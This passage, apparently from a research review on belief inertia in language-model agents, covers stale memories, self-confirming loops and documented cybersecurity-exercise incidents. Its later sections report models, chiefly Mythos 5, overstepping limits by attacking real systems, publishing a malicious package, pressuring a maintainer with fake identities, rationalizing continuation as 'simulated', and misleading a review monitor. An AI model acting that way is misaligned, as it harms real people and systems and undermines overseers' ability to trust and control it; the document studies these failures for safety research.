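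The experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation before acting, searching it first in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was out of date. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recognized that the current tool description no longer listed a field but used it anyway, because "The tool accepted duration_minutes before". Reusing a method that worked is sensible if tools seldom change, and agents with current experience did very well that way. The tests used six fairly small or inexpensive models, so they don't show how often the strongest agents make this mistake.

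### More old text than new

One explanation is that more of the text in the agent's context supports the old belief. After a change, dozens of lines, including the agent's own earlier statements, may fit the old state while only one fits the new. Ten successful calls to a tool suggest that it rarely changes, but none of them can reveal a change made afterward.

Agents adapt less well to a change when they have seen more text from before it. When Xu and colleagues gave agents one, three or ten earlier tasks on the old version of a service, success on the changed version fell from 46% to 33% and then 26%. Huang and colleagues helped five programming agents in three cumulative steps. They first told the agents that something had changed, then also let them reread the current state, and finally also deleted the dialogue from before the change. Deleting the dialogue raised success the most for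 four of the five agents, with a gain of 5.5 points for MiniMax-M2.7. Even with all three steps, the agents succeeded in only 11% to 18% of cases.

But agents can keep acting on outdated beliefs even when old text doesn't outnumber new text. In cases where agents had overlooked an observation, Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, which included the contradicting observation. The agents still ignored it in 95% of the cases. In STALE, the old and new remarks have one conversation each, and most models still fail. Chao and colleagues examined how two Qwen models distribute their attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the next word. On practical requests, the models tended to give relatively more weight to the newer conversation when they answered correctly. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show why they gave that conversation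 less weight in the other cases.

### Notes without conditions or dates

Agents often replace long histories with summaries, which can drop the qualification that made a statement true. "This worked on the March version" may become "this works", but the evidence that this causes much belief inertia is weak. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, 60% to 73% of the notes that agents wrote for themselves recorded the old field or value. Yet agents that relied on notes lost only 20 to 30 percentage points when the service changed, compared with 53 for agents with the full conversation. The agents that relied on notes also searched the documentation more often. Adding the version number to the notes reduced the loss only from 27 points to 20, so a missing qualification was not the main problem. EVU also helped, even though it replaces most of the history with a summary.

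More evidence supports the lack of an expiry date as a cause. Suppose a fact about a user has a 2% chance of changing each week. After 30 weeks, the probability that it is still true is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. A memory store that returns the entry as if it were new has the same flaw as a Kalman filter with no process noise. A single expiry date for all entries wouldn't work either, because a birthday never changes but a commute might change next month.

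LightMem, the best existing memory system in the STALE tests, has no such mechanism. When a new remark arrived, the system found the outdated entry among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating, so both versions usually stayed in the store. When someone later asked about cycling, the old entry about cycling ranked first far more often than the one about the broken leg, because the system searches for similar wording. Even when it retrieved the new remark, it answered 56% of direct questions and 79% of practical requests incorrectly.

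Marking entries as outdated helps only if the search uses the marks. *StaleBench* (2026) tested Graphiti, a memory system that correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid. Its default search ignored the marks and put a current fact first only 35% of the time, compared with 83% when the search was changed to use them. Other memory systems also have trouble with changing facts. In *EvalMem* (2026), all seven systems scored lower on a benchmark with changing facts than on an older one, by 7.3 points on average, although the two benchmarks may differ in other ways.

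### Treating the intended result as achieved

An agent may also record an intended action as if it had happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains that common designs treat a tool's response as an accurate account of the action's effect, although the response can be missing, late or inconsistent with the real state. The meeting without participants is an example. In the experiments with complete documentation, agents reported 347 of 348 failed tasks as done. Their belief was not unreasonable, because the service had reported accepting the request.

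In a variation on the experiment, Xu and colleagues made the service return the stored meeting or task after every request, so that the agent could see what had happened. The success rate rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the wrong result and did nothing about it.

Telling agents to look up the stored result themselves, and to correct any mismatch, raised success to 91% but also increased model calls per task from 2.9 to 6.5. With incomplete documentation, the same instruction raised success from 23% to 69%. A notice that the service had been updated barely helped, and an instruction to read the documentation worked only if it appeared next to the request and the documentation contained the answer.

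The ALFWorld measurements also partly fit this explanation, because the wrong belief appeared as soon as the agent acted. But the agent that overlooked the knife kept believing that it had yet to find one, rather than assuming success. In both cases, the agent settled on an outcome before reading the result.

Agents can also trust observations too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted tool results. The models adopted false web search results 68% of the time on average, and false results often replaced correct answers that the models gave without tools. Sometimes a model questioned the result in its reasoning, or even stated the right answer, and still adopted the false one. Giving every observation more weight would have made these errors worse. Instructions to verify results reduced them while largely preserving accuracy when the tools were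 right.

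## How can a belief produce the evidence that confirms it?

In a self-confirming loop, an agent's belief affects the evidence for it. The agent may misread what it sees because of the belief, stop looking where it could find out that it is wrong, or mistake its own earlier output for new evidence about the world. Further evidence can then make it more certain of something false. An agent that only overlooks an observation also keeps a belief it should have dropped, but the observation is still there and may correct the belief later.

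### Misreading contrary evidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who has to decide between two hypotheses, A and B, that start out equally likely. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the true hypothesis with probability $t > 1/2$. Once the person leans toward one hypothesis, they misread each signal against it as a signal for it with probability $q$. They don't know they do this, and otherwise they apply Bayes' rule correctly.

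Suppose A is true but the person leans toward B. A signal then seems to support B either because it really does or because it supports A and the person misreads it:

$$P(\text{signal seems to support B}) = (1-t) + tq$$

With $t = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$, this is 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51. Although 70% of the signals support A, the person counts 51% of all signals as support for B, so the wrong belief tends to get stronger. This happens whenever $q$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2t)$, which is about 0.29 here. If $q$ is lower, the person eventually abandons B and becomes certain of A.

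Even above the threshold, most people in the model end up with the right belief, because the first signal is usually right and misreading then favours the true hypothesis. Rabin and Schrag derive the probability of becoming permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis. It is about 2% for $t = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$, 13% for $t = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$, and 34% with weaker signals ($t = 0.6$) and the same $q$. In the 13% case, a person with unlimited evidence always becomes certain but is right only 87% of the time.

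A wrong first impression makes a lasting error much more likely. If someone starts out 60% sure of the wrong hypothesis, receives signals that are right 55% of the time and misreads a third of the contrary ones, they have a nearly 80% chance of ending up certain of it.

Ignoring contrary signals, as a tracker's validation gate does, has a similar effect, but the person has to ignore more of them. With $t = 0.7$, they would have to ignore more than 57% of the contrary signals for the ones they still count to favour B.

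Some evidence suggests that people misread in this way. Rabin and Schrag cite a 1991 study by Plous, who gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology identical accounts of the Three Mile Island accident and a false military alert. Among supporters, 54% became more favourable and 7% less favourable, while 45% of opponents became more opposed and 7% less opposed. But people with different background beliefs can reasonably draw different lessons from the same event. A supporter, for example, may take a contained accident as evidence that the safeguards work. Rabin and Schrag also mention more mixed results from a related experiment, and they don't estimate $q$ from any of these studies, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

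### Taking one's own choice as a clue

A system can also read every observation correctly and still go wrong by counting its own actions as observations. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

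Now the model acts in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and updates on this choice as it would on the expert's:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{chose 1}) = \frac{P(\text{chose 1} \mid \text{prize in 1})\,P(\text{prize in 1})}{P(\text{chose 1})} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = 1$$

The model is now certain of a prize, though it will find a frog half the time. The expert's choice was a clue because it depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice doesn't depend on that. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $do(\text{chose 1})$, and leaves out the factor for how probable the choice was:

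$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{chose 1})) = P(\text{prize in 1}) = \tfrac12$$

Opening the box would correct this mistake at once. In a longer example, feedback may not correct the model's error. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with machine 1, by three. But if the model also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, that multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two updates double the odds, so losing on machine 3 makes the model more confident that it is the best.

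Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs of each method, and machine 1 is the best in all of them. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing machine 1 by the end of each run.

The problem doesn't arise if the model can see everything that guided the expert, because the expert's choice then adds no information. It is also small if the observations nearly reveal the hidden fact. It is most serious when the model makes a series of choices with little informative feedback, as a language model often does when writing a long answer. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote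 a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the texts it learned from, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and go on to write more about Maxwell.

Douglas and colleagues also tested the effect on a small trained network. It learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from records of experts who knew the combination. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, but the other five changed from game to game, so the network had to guess them. Because the experts' locks always opened, the network predicted that its own would too. On a measure of how far its predictions of success were from the truth, where zero is a perfect match, it scored 1.39. After further training on its own games, labelled with whether the lock had opened, the score fell to 0.18. The network still opened only about 17% of the locks,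 compared with 16% before, so the training had mainly made its predictions more accurate. The test used a toy game and a three-layer network, and the researchers left full-scale language models to future work.

### Counting one report several times

Suppose two robots share an estimate of a distance with variance 4. The first sends it to the second, which sends it back. If the first robot merges the returned estimate with its own as though they were independent, it adds their precisions, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and calculates a variance of 2. After another exchange, in which both robots do the same, it calculates a variance of 1. After ten exchanges, the calculated variance is about 0.004, a standard deviation of 0.06, although the true standard deviation is still 2. The robots have taken no new measurement, and the estimate hasn't changed. Circular inference, the account of psychosis in which the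 brain counts its own predictions repeatedly, describes the same kind of error.

Engineers call this double counting. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues also call it "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*. It is easy to avoid with two robots, but in a large network an estimate can pass through many robots before it returns mixed with new readings. Forsling and colleagues write that keeping track of the shared information is generally cumbersome or even impossible. In *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, Graf (2026) warns that the assumption that errors are independent routinely fails when several robots work together.

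The standard remedy is covariance intersection, which Noack, Sijs and colleagues credit to a 1997 paper by Julier and Uhlmann, who later found the flaw in robot mapping described earlier. It merges estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$, with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, by

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad \frac{x}{P} = \frac{\omega\,x_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,x_2}{P_2}$$

where the weight $\omega$ is between 0 and 1. Since the two weights add up to 1, merging an estimate with a copy of itself just returns the same estimate and the same variance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the result is consistent whatever the true correlation between the estimates, which means that the claimed variance is never smaller than the real one. This guarantee requires honest inputs. If one robot's variance is already too small, covariance intersection passes the overconfidence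 on.

The drawback is lost precision. The table shows the variance each method calculates for three pairs of estimates. In the middle row, each robot has combined a shared report with one reading of its own, and the report and the readings all have variance 4.

| What the two estimates have in common | Treated as independent | Overlap known exactly | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (variance 4 each) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
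| One shared report (variance 2 each) | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Nothing (variance 4 each) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, the robots could have halved their variance, but covariance intersection gives them no improvement. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the method's estimates as pessimistic because the method treats all the data as totally correlated.

The method is more useful when robots estimate several quantities. Suppose one robot knows its target's east-west position with variance 1 and its north-south position with variance 9, and the other robot has the reverse. With $\omega = 1/2$, the merged variance is 1.8 in both directions, which is twice the 0.9 that independent estimates would allow but far below the 9 that each robot had in its worse direction. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee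 a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a better method may exist.

### Never testing the alternative

An agent that neither misreads nor double counts evidence can still keep a false belief if that belief stops it from collecting evidence to the contrary. Suppose a familiar tool works 50% of the time and a new one works 75% of the time. The agent starts with no information about the new tool, so it considers every success rate equally likely. It uses the new tool as long as its estimate of that tool's success rate is at least 50%. If the estimate falls below 50%, the agent goes back to the familiar tool for good and collects no more evidence about the new one.

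Under Bayes' rule, an agent's estimate of the new tool's success rate falls below 50% as soon as the tool has failed more often than it has succeeded. This happens on the first try for a quarter of agents and at some point for a third, who then permanently reject the better tool. An agent whose first try fails estimates the success rate at 33%, and the estimate stays there because the agent never uses the tool again.

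In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named the corresponding situation in games a "self-confirming equilibrium." Each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything that happens in play. But the beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, and because no one does, the players don't discover the error. For example, a firm that stays out of a market because it expects its rivals to start a price war may be wrong about them for decades without finding out.

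The agent in the example can use the familiar tool a million times and learn its success rate almost exactly without learning anything about the new one. Comparing its predictions with its results wouldn't reveal the problem either, since its predictions about the familiar tool are correct. It has to try the new tool now and then even though it seems worse, and if it really is worse, each try is less likely to succeed. Agents in the tool-switching experiment had the same problem when they left out the group of tools that had never worked.

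### Training on one's own labels

Developers often have far more unlabelled data than labelled data, and they can have a model label the rest and then train on the results. Suppose the model starts with ten labelled photographs of similar-looking birds, seven of them labelled "sparrow", and estimates that 70% of such birds are sparrows. It can't tell the next ten birds apart, so it gives each the most likely label, "sparrow". Now 17 of the 20 labels are "sparrow", and its estimate rises to 85%. After another ten photographs labelled the same way, it is 90%.

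If the system instead assigns "sparrow" at random 70% of the time, its estimate stays at 70% on average. But the estimate now appears to rest on 20 labels rather than 10. Because the system has counted the same evidence twice, a later correction will move the estimate less than it should. If the system recognizes some of the birds reliably, it can still use the new photographs to learn more about what a sparrow can look like.

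Ortega and colleagues similarly write that if a language model's text ends up in the data for its next round of training, relearning from it will only confirm the model's biases. In the padlock experiment, by contrast, training on the network's own games reduced its error, because the labels came from the padlock, which determined whether the network's moves had worked.

### Earlier mistakes in the context

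A language-model agent's earlier steps stay in its context, so it rereads its own output even when it isn't being trained. If those steps contain mistakes, the agent may make more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs, with labels for individual steps in the two kinds of task shown here.

| Next step is wrong | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
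|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

After their first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the final step looked correct by itself.

These figures could arise without one mistake causing the next, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose each step had a 50% chance of being wrong in a tenth of runs and a 1% chance in the rest, regardless of whether the previous step was correct. Steps would then be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, close to the real figures for software engineering.

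To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, edited the models' conversation histories. They gave the models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them was wrong. They counted an answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the models weren't penalized for inheriting an error.

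The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but got worse when it contained errors, so the length of the history wasn't the only reason. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

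Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, were an exception. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct answers, which may have weakened their tendency to continue the text in the same pattern, or they may be less exposed to old mistakes because their earlier reasoning is removed from the context. Most leading agents now reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in them. But a model that is adding numbers can safely ignore everything before the last total, and an agent repairing software can't ignore its history in that way.

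For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled this effect. These estimates are rough because it is hard to tell from notes why an agent repeated a mistake.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task, using 22 models and 108 tasks. A tool call counted as off the usual path if fewer than about half of the successful runs had used that tool. After one such call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes this design and the altered histories as strong enough to support causal claims. That seems generous for Lee's step-to-step figure,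 because a detour usually takes several calls, so one unusual call would often follow another even if the first did no harm.

### Faulty results that come back as facts

An agent can also build on an old error without making a new one. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses in which later questions depend on earlier results. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common was a correct step applied to a wrong intermediate result from an earlier turn.

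Storing results makes this worse if the agent loses track of where they came from. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a customer's contract ends in March, and writes "contract ends in March" in its notes. Later it reads the note and treats it as an independent source that is right nine times in ten. The odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5, so the agent is now 93% sure. If it then copies the statement into a report and treats the report as another such source, it will be more than 99% sure, although it has learned nothing new about the contract.

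An agent usually looks up stored notes with a tool, and models can readily believe what a tool returns. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 accepted false claims presented as tool results in 14 of 24 cases, and in 7 of 24 in a repeat four days later. In a separate run, the model also had a tool for checking claims against a reliable source. It used that tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false claim in the 96 that contained one. The instructions differed between the runs, so the checking tool may not explain the whole difference. The experimenter also planted the false claims, and an agent might treat its own old mistakes differently.

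### Agents that repeat one another

Agreement among several agents is strong evidence only if they reached their answers separately. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and all independently choose the same one of two equally likely answers, that answer has a 98.6% chance of being correct. If four of them copied the first, the chance is still 70%.

Copying can be reasonable for each agent. Suppose a hundred agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has one private clue that is right 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier answers but not the earlier clues. An agent follows its own clue when the evidence is tied. Once the clues that can be inferred from earlier answers favour "yes" by two, the next agent should say "yes" even if its own clue says "no", because two clues outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position, so the others can no longer infer its clue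 from its answer. Economists call this an informational cascade.

In this example, the group settles on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time. If all hundred agents answered before seeing anyone else's answer, the majority would almost never be wrong. The agents have enough evidence between them to correct the mistake, but each one shares only its conclusion. A hundred matching answers may therefore contain only as much information as two clues, and anyone who counts them as a hundred independent opinions will be almost certain of an answer that is wrong about one time in six.

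## Did a Claude model believe that the real internet was a simulation?

The agents in the last two sections made their mistakes in games, simulators and small test services. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, attacked real computer systems while repeatedly writing that they were part of a simulation. Anthropic has since tested in detail whether the model believed this, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied a similar incident of its own.

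### What happened

Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden text. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The practice network was simulated, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercise, had left the internet connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

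Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881. By about action 70 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and it succeeded at about action 1,400. Fifteen real machines installed the package. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

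Soon after choosing this plan, the model wrote that on the real internet the plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. It didn't recognize the organizations that certified the secure connections, although they were genuine, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. Gemini 3 had similarly dismissed the year 2025. When security scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

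### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic attributed all this to a false belief, and called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep the belief. In September, a full assessment by Anthropic named two faults, biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

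The July account relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. By then, Anthropic had questioned copies of the model at many points in the run, rerun the model from edited records and examined the model's internal activity.

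These tests can help distinguish two interpretations. In one, the belief was anchored, meaning the false instruction created such a strong expectation that Mythos 5 misread the later evidence but sincerely acted on what it believed. In the other, the simulation was an excuse the model gave because it allowed the task to continue. If the belief was anchored, changing it should change the model's actions. If it was an excuse, what the model says about the simulation should depend on what it is doing and who is asking.

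It was reasonable at first to expect a simulation. Practice networks often include realistic details, and many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the websites involved were simulated, which they were. Anthropic suggests that such training may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

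### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during the run, by itself, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

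The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked the separate instances a direct question and they had not read that the environment was simulated. But a strong expectation only justifies still believing in a simulation after a realistic output. It doesn't make that output evidence for a simulation, and evidence against a simulation should accumulate over many outputs. If someone is 99.9% sure of a simulation and then sees ten independent outputs, each twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, they should end up only about 49% sure. The outputs the model saw were not independent, since a single good replica of the internet could explain many of them, and a perfect replica could explain any output. Both readings predict a gap of this kind, so the gap is evidence of bias but doesn't reveal the cause.

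### Answers that changed during the run

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The table gives approximate figures.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after deciding to publish the package (action 70) | 88% |
| Until action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| From then until the first summary (action 870) | 5% to 25% |
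| After the first summary, including publication | Near 0% |
| After the second summary (action 1,690) | 40%, then 30% |

The model acknowledged the danger most often just after deciding on the plan, and much less while carrying it out. If the instructions had anchored its belief in a simulation, that belief should have been strongest at the start and weakened as evidence accumulated that the internet was real. The pattern favours the explanation that the belief was an excuse, but a self-confirming loop could produce the same decline without any motive, because every remark about "the simulation" stayed in the model's context and could support the next one.

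The summaries in the table replaced the model's history when its context filled up. The first was followed by a drop to almost nothing and the second by a jump to about 40%, although nothing outside the model had changed either time. These changes fit the suggestion from the coin-toss experiments that language models re-estimate the strength of a belief from the text each time. They also make it doubtful that Mythos 5 held any single belief throughout the run.

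The answers also depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not see. A sincere belief shouldn't depend on the audience. The model acknowledged harm slightly less often right after dangerous actions than after others (13% against 17%), but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

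When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when challenged.

Even a 5% chance that the target was real should have mattered. The odds would then be 19 to 1 that it was simulated, so going ahead would make sense only if harming a real system were less than 19 times as bad as needlessly abandoning a practice exercise. Anthropic treats recklessness as a separate fault because a model that judged the odds accurately could still have acted wrongly.

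### Editing the evidence

In another set of tests, Anthropic returned to a point in the record, changed what the model had just seen and let it continue. When Anthropic added signs of a real system at action 67, as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of cases in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of cases, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system or a fake one. At action 58, before the model had done any harm, that rate stayed between 74% and 89%.

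The model's belief may have changed much less than the wording of its reasoning did. Writing that something "might" be real is a weak statement. When Anthropic asked afterwards whether the actions could affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17% of cases with the added signs and 10% without them, a difference within the margin of error. The anchored-belief reading may therefore still hold, even though the model's statements changed and its actions didn't.

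The effect was much larger when the output included a single unambiguous line identifying a host as on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original route to publication, and in 22% of these continuations it searched for a simulated place to upload the package instead. So whether the target was real made a difference to the model's choices. An anchored belief explains this well, since strong enough evidence should overcome it. The excuse explanation also works, but only if the model needs an excuse that the evidence hasn't plainly ruled out.

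Anthropic then tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The table shows how often it stopped when reminded.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Model stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The reminder was about permission, so it should have worked whether or not the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic calls the decline in the reminder's effect a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in incidents involving two other models. Belief inertia in household games looked similar, with agents staying on course despite what they had just read. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original run, so they would show a model already ignoring it. Language models tend to continue the pattern in their context, so this test may exaggerate how quickly a reminder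 would lose its effect in a live run.

### Signs inside the model

Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. In 4% of 2,430 answers that denied any harm, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalization, for example "building a justification for continuing".

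This is weak evidence because the tool can invent things, and because a model that argues for carrying on is building a justification whether or not it believes the argument. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

The other tests have limits too. Language models did most of the classifying, and Anthropic could not check all of their judgements by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. "What's going on?" often produced a different account from "Are you connected to the real internet?" All the results above come from one long run.

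The results fit best with a mix of belief and excuse. Pressure to finish the task affected how the model read the evidence, and the conclusion it reached still had some influence on what it did. The two readings are compatible because people can sincerely believe what suits them. An anchored belief alone doesn't explain why the model's answers depended on its audience or why it withdrew its admissions when challenged, and an excuse alone doesn't easily explain why one clear line stopped the original plan.

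Mythos 5's reasoning also misled another model, one of the monitors Anthropic uses to review records after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### A model that tested its surroundings

Unlike Mythos 5, an internal research model of about the same capability investigated whether its surroundings were real. Its practice target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model reached the real internet while looking for it. It used about 50,000 tokens on tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it thought were other competitors' targets, and broke into one.

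The tests failed because the model misread the results. Separate instances judged 66% of its observations to be signs of the real internet, but the model had labelled only 31% that way during the run. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted bias, conceding at least some in every answer and also revising its conclusion in 28% of them.

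Later in the run, the model recognized a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. The September experiments made the stop look more like luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that the environment was simulated.

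Anthropic also gave the model a command for ending the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. With this command, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When it was shown clear evidence that the internet was real but not given the command, it did not attack anything, but it always went looking for another simulated target. An impossible task with no way out therefore seems to have been a large part of the problem.

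### A model that knew its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and in four runs the model found and attacked that company's website. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorization. When asked who had authorized it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

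Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour in response to evidence about what it was permitted to do, but not in response to evidence that the company was real. It continued to interact with the company's system in about 69% of replays from the original record, and in 67% after Anthropic added a domain registration showing that the business was years old. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 would have passed a test of whether it knew that it was on the real internet.

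Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually broke into another organization's system. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it assumed that whatever it could reach belonged to the exercise.

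### The incident in the UK

UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July 2026. In this test, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, calls the evidence on what the agent believed "a mixed picture".

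Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, followed this up for the institute. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work, with simulated tool responses, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in three of 25 runs.

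Nobody had told Mythos 5 in this test that it had no internet access, so that false statement can't be the only source of the idea that real people were simulated. The exercise itself could still have suggested it. The gap between the models' answers and actions is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief, but the gap depends partly on what they were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they said an attack would cause real harm. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap.

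Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also have these files, so the file is no evidence either way. In 2% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited material that it had posted itself. All the invalid arguments favoured a simulation. Carelessness alone should produce some errors in the other direction, but a strong expectation or a motive could make them all favour a simulation.

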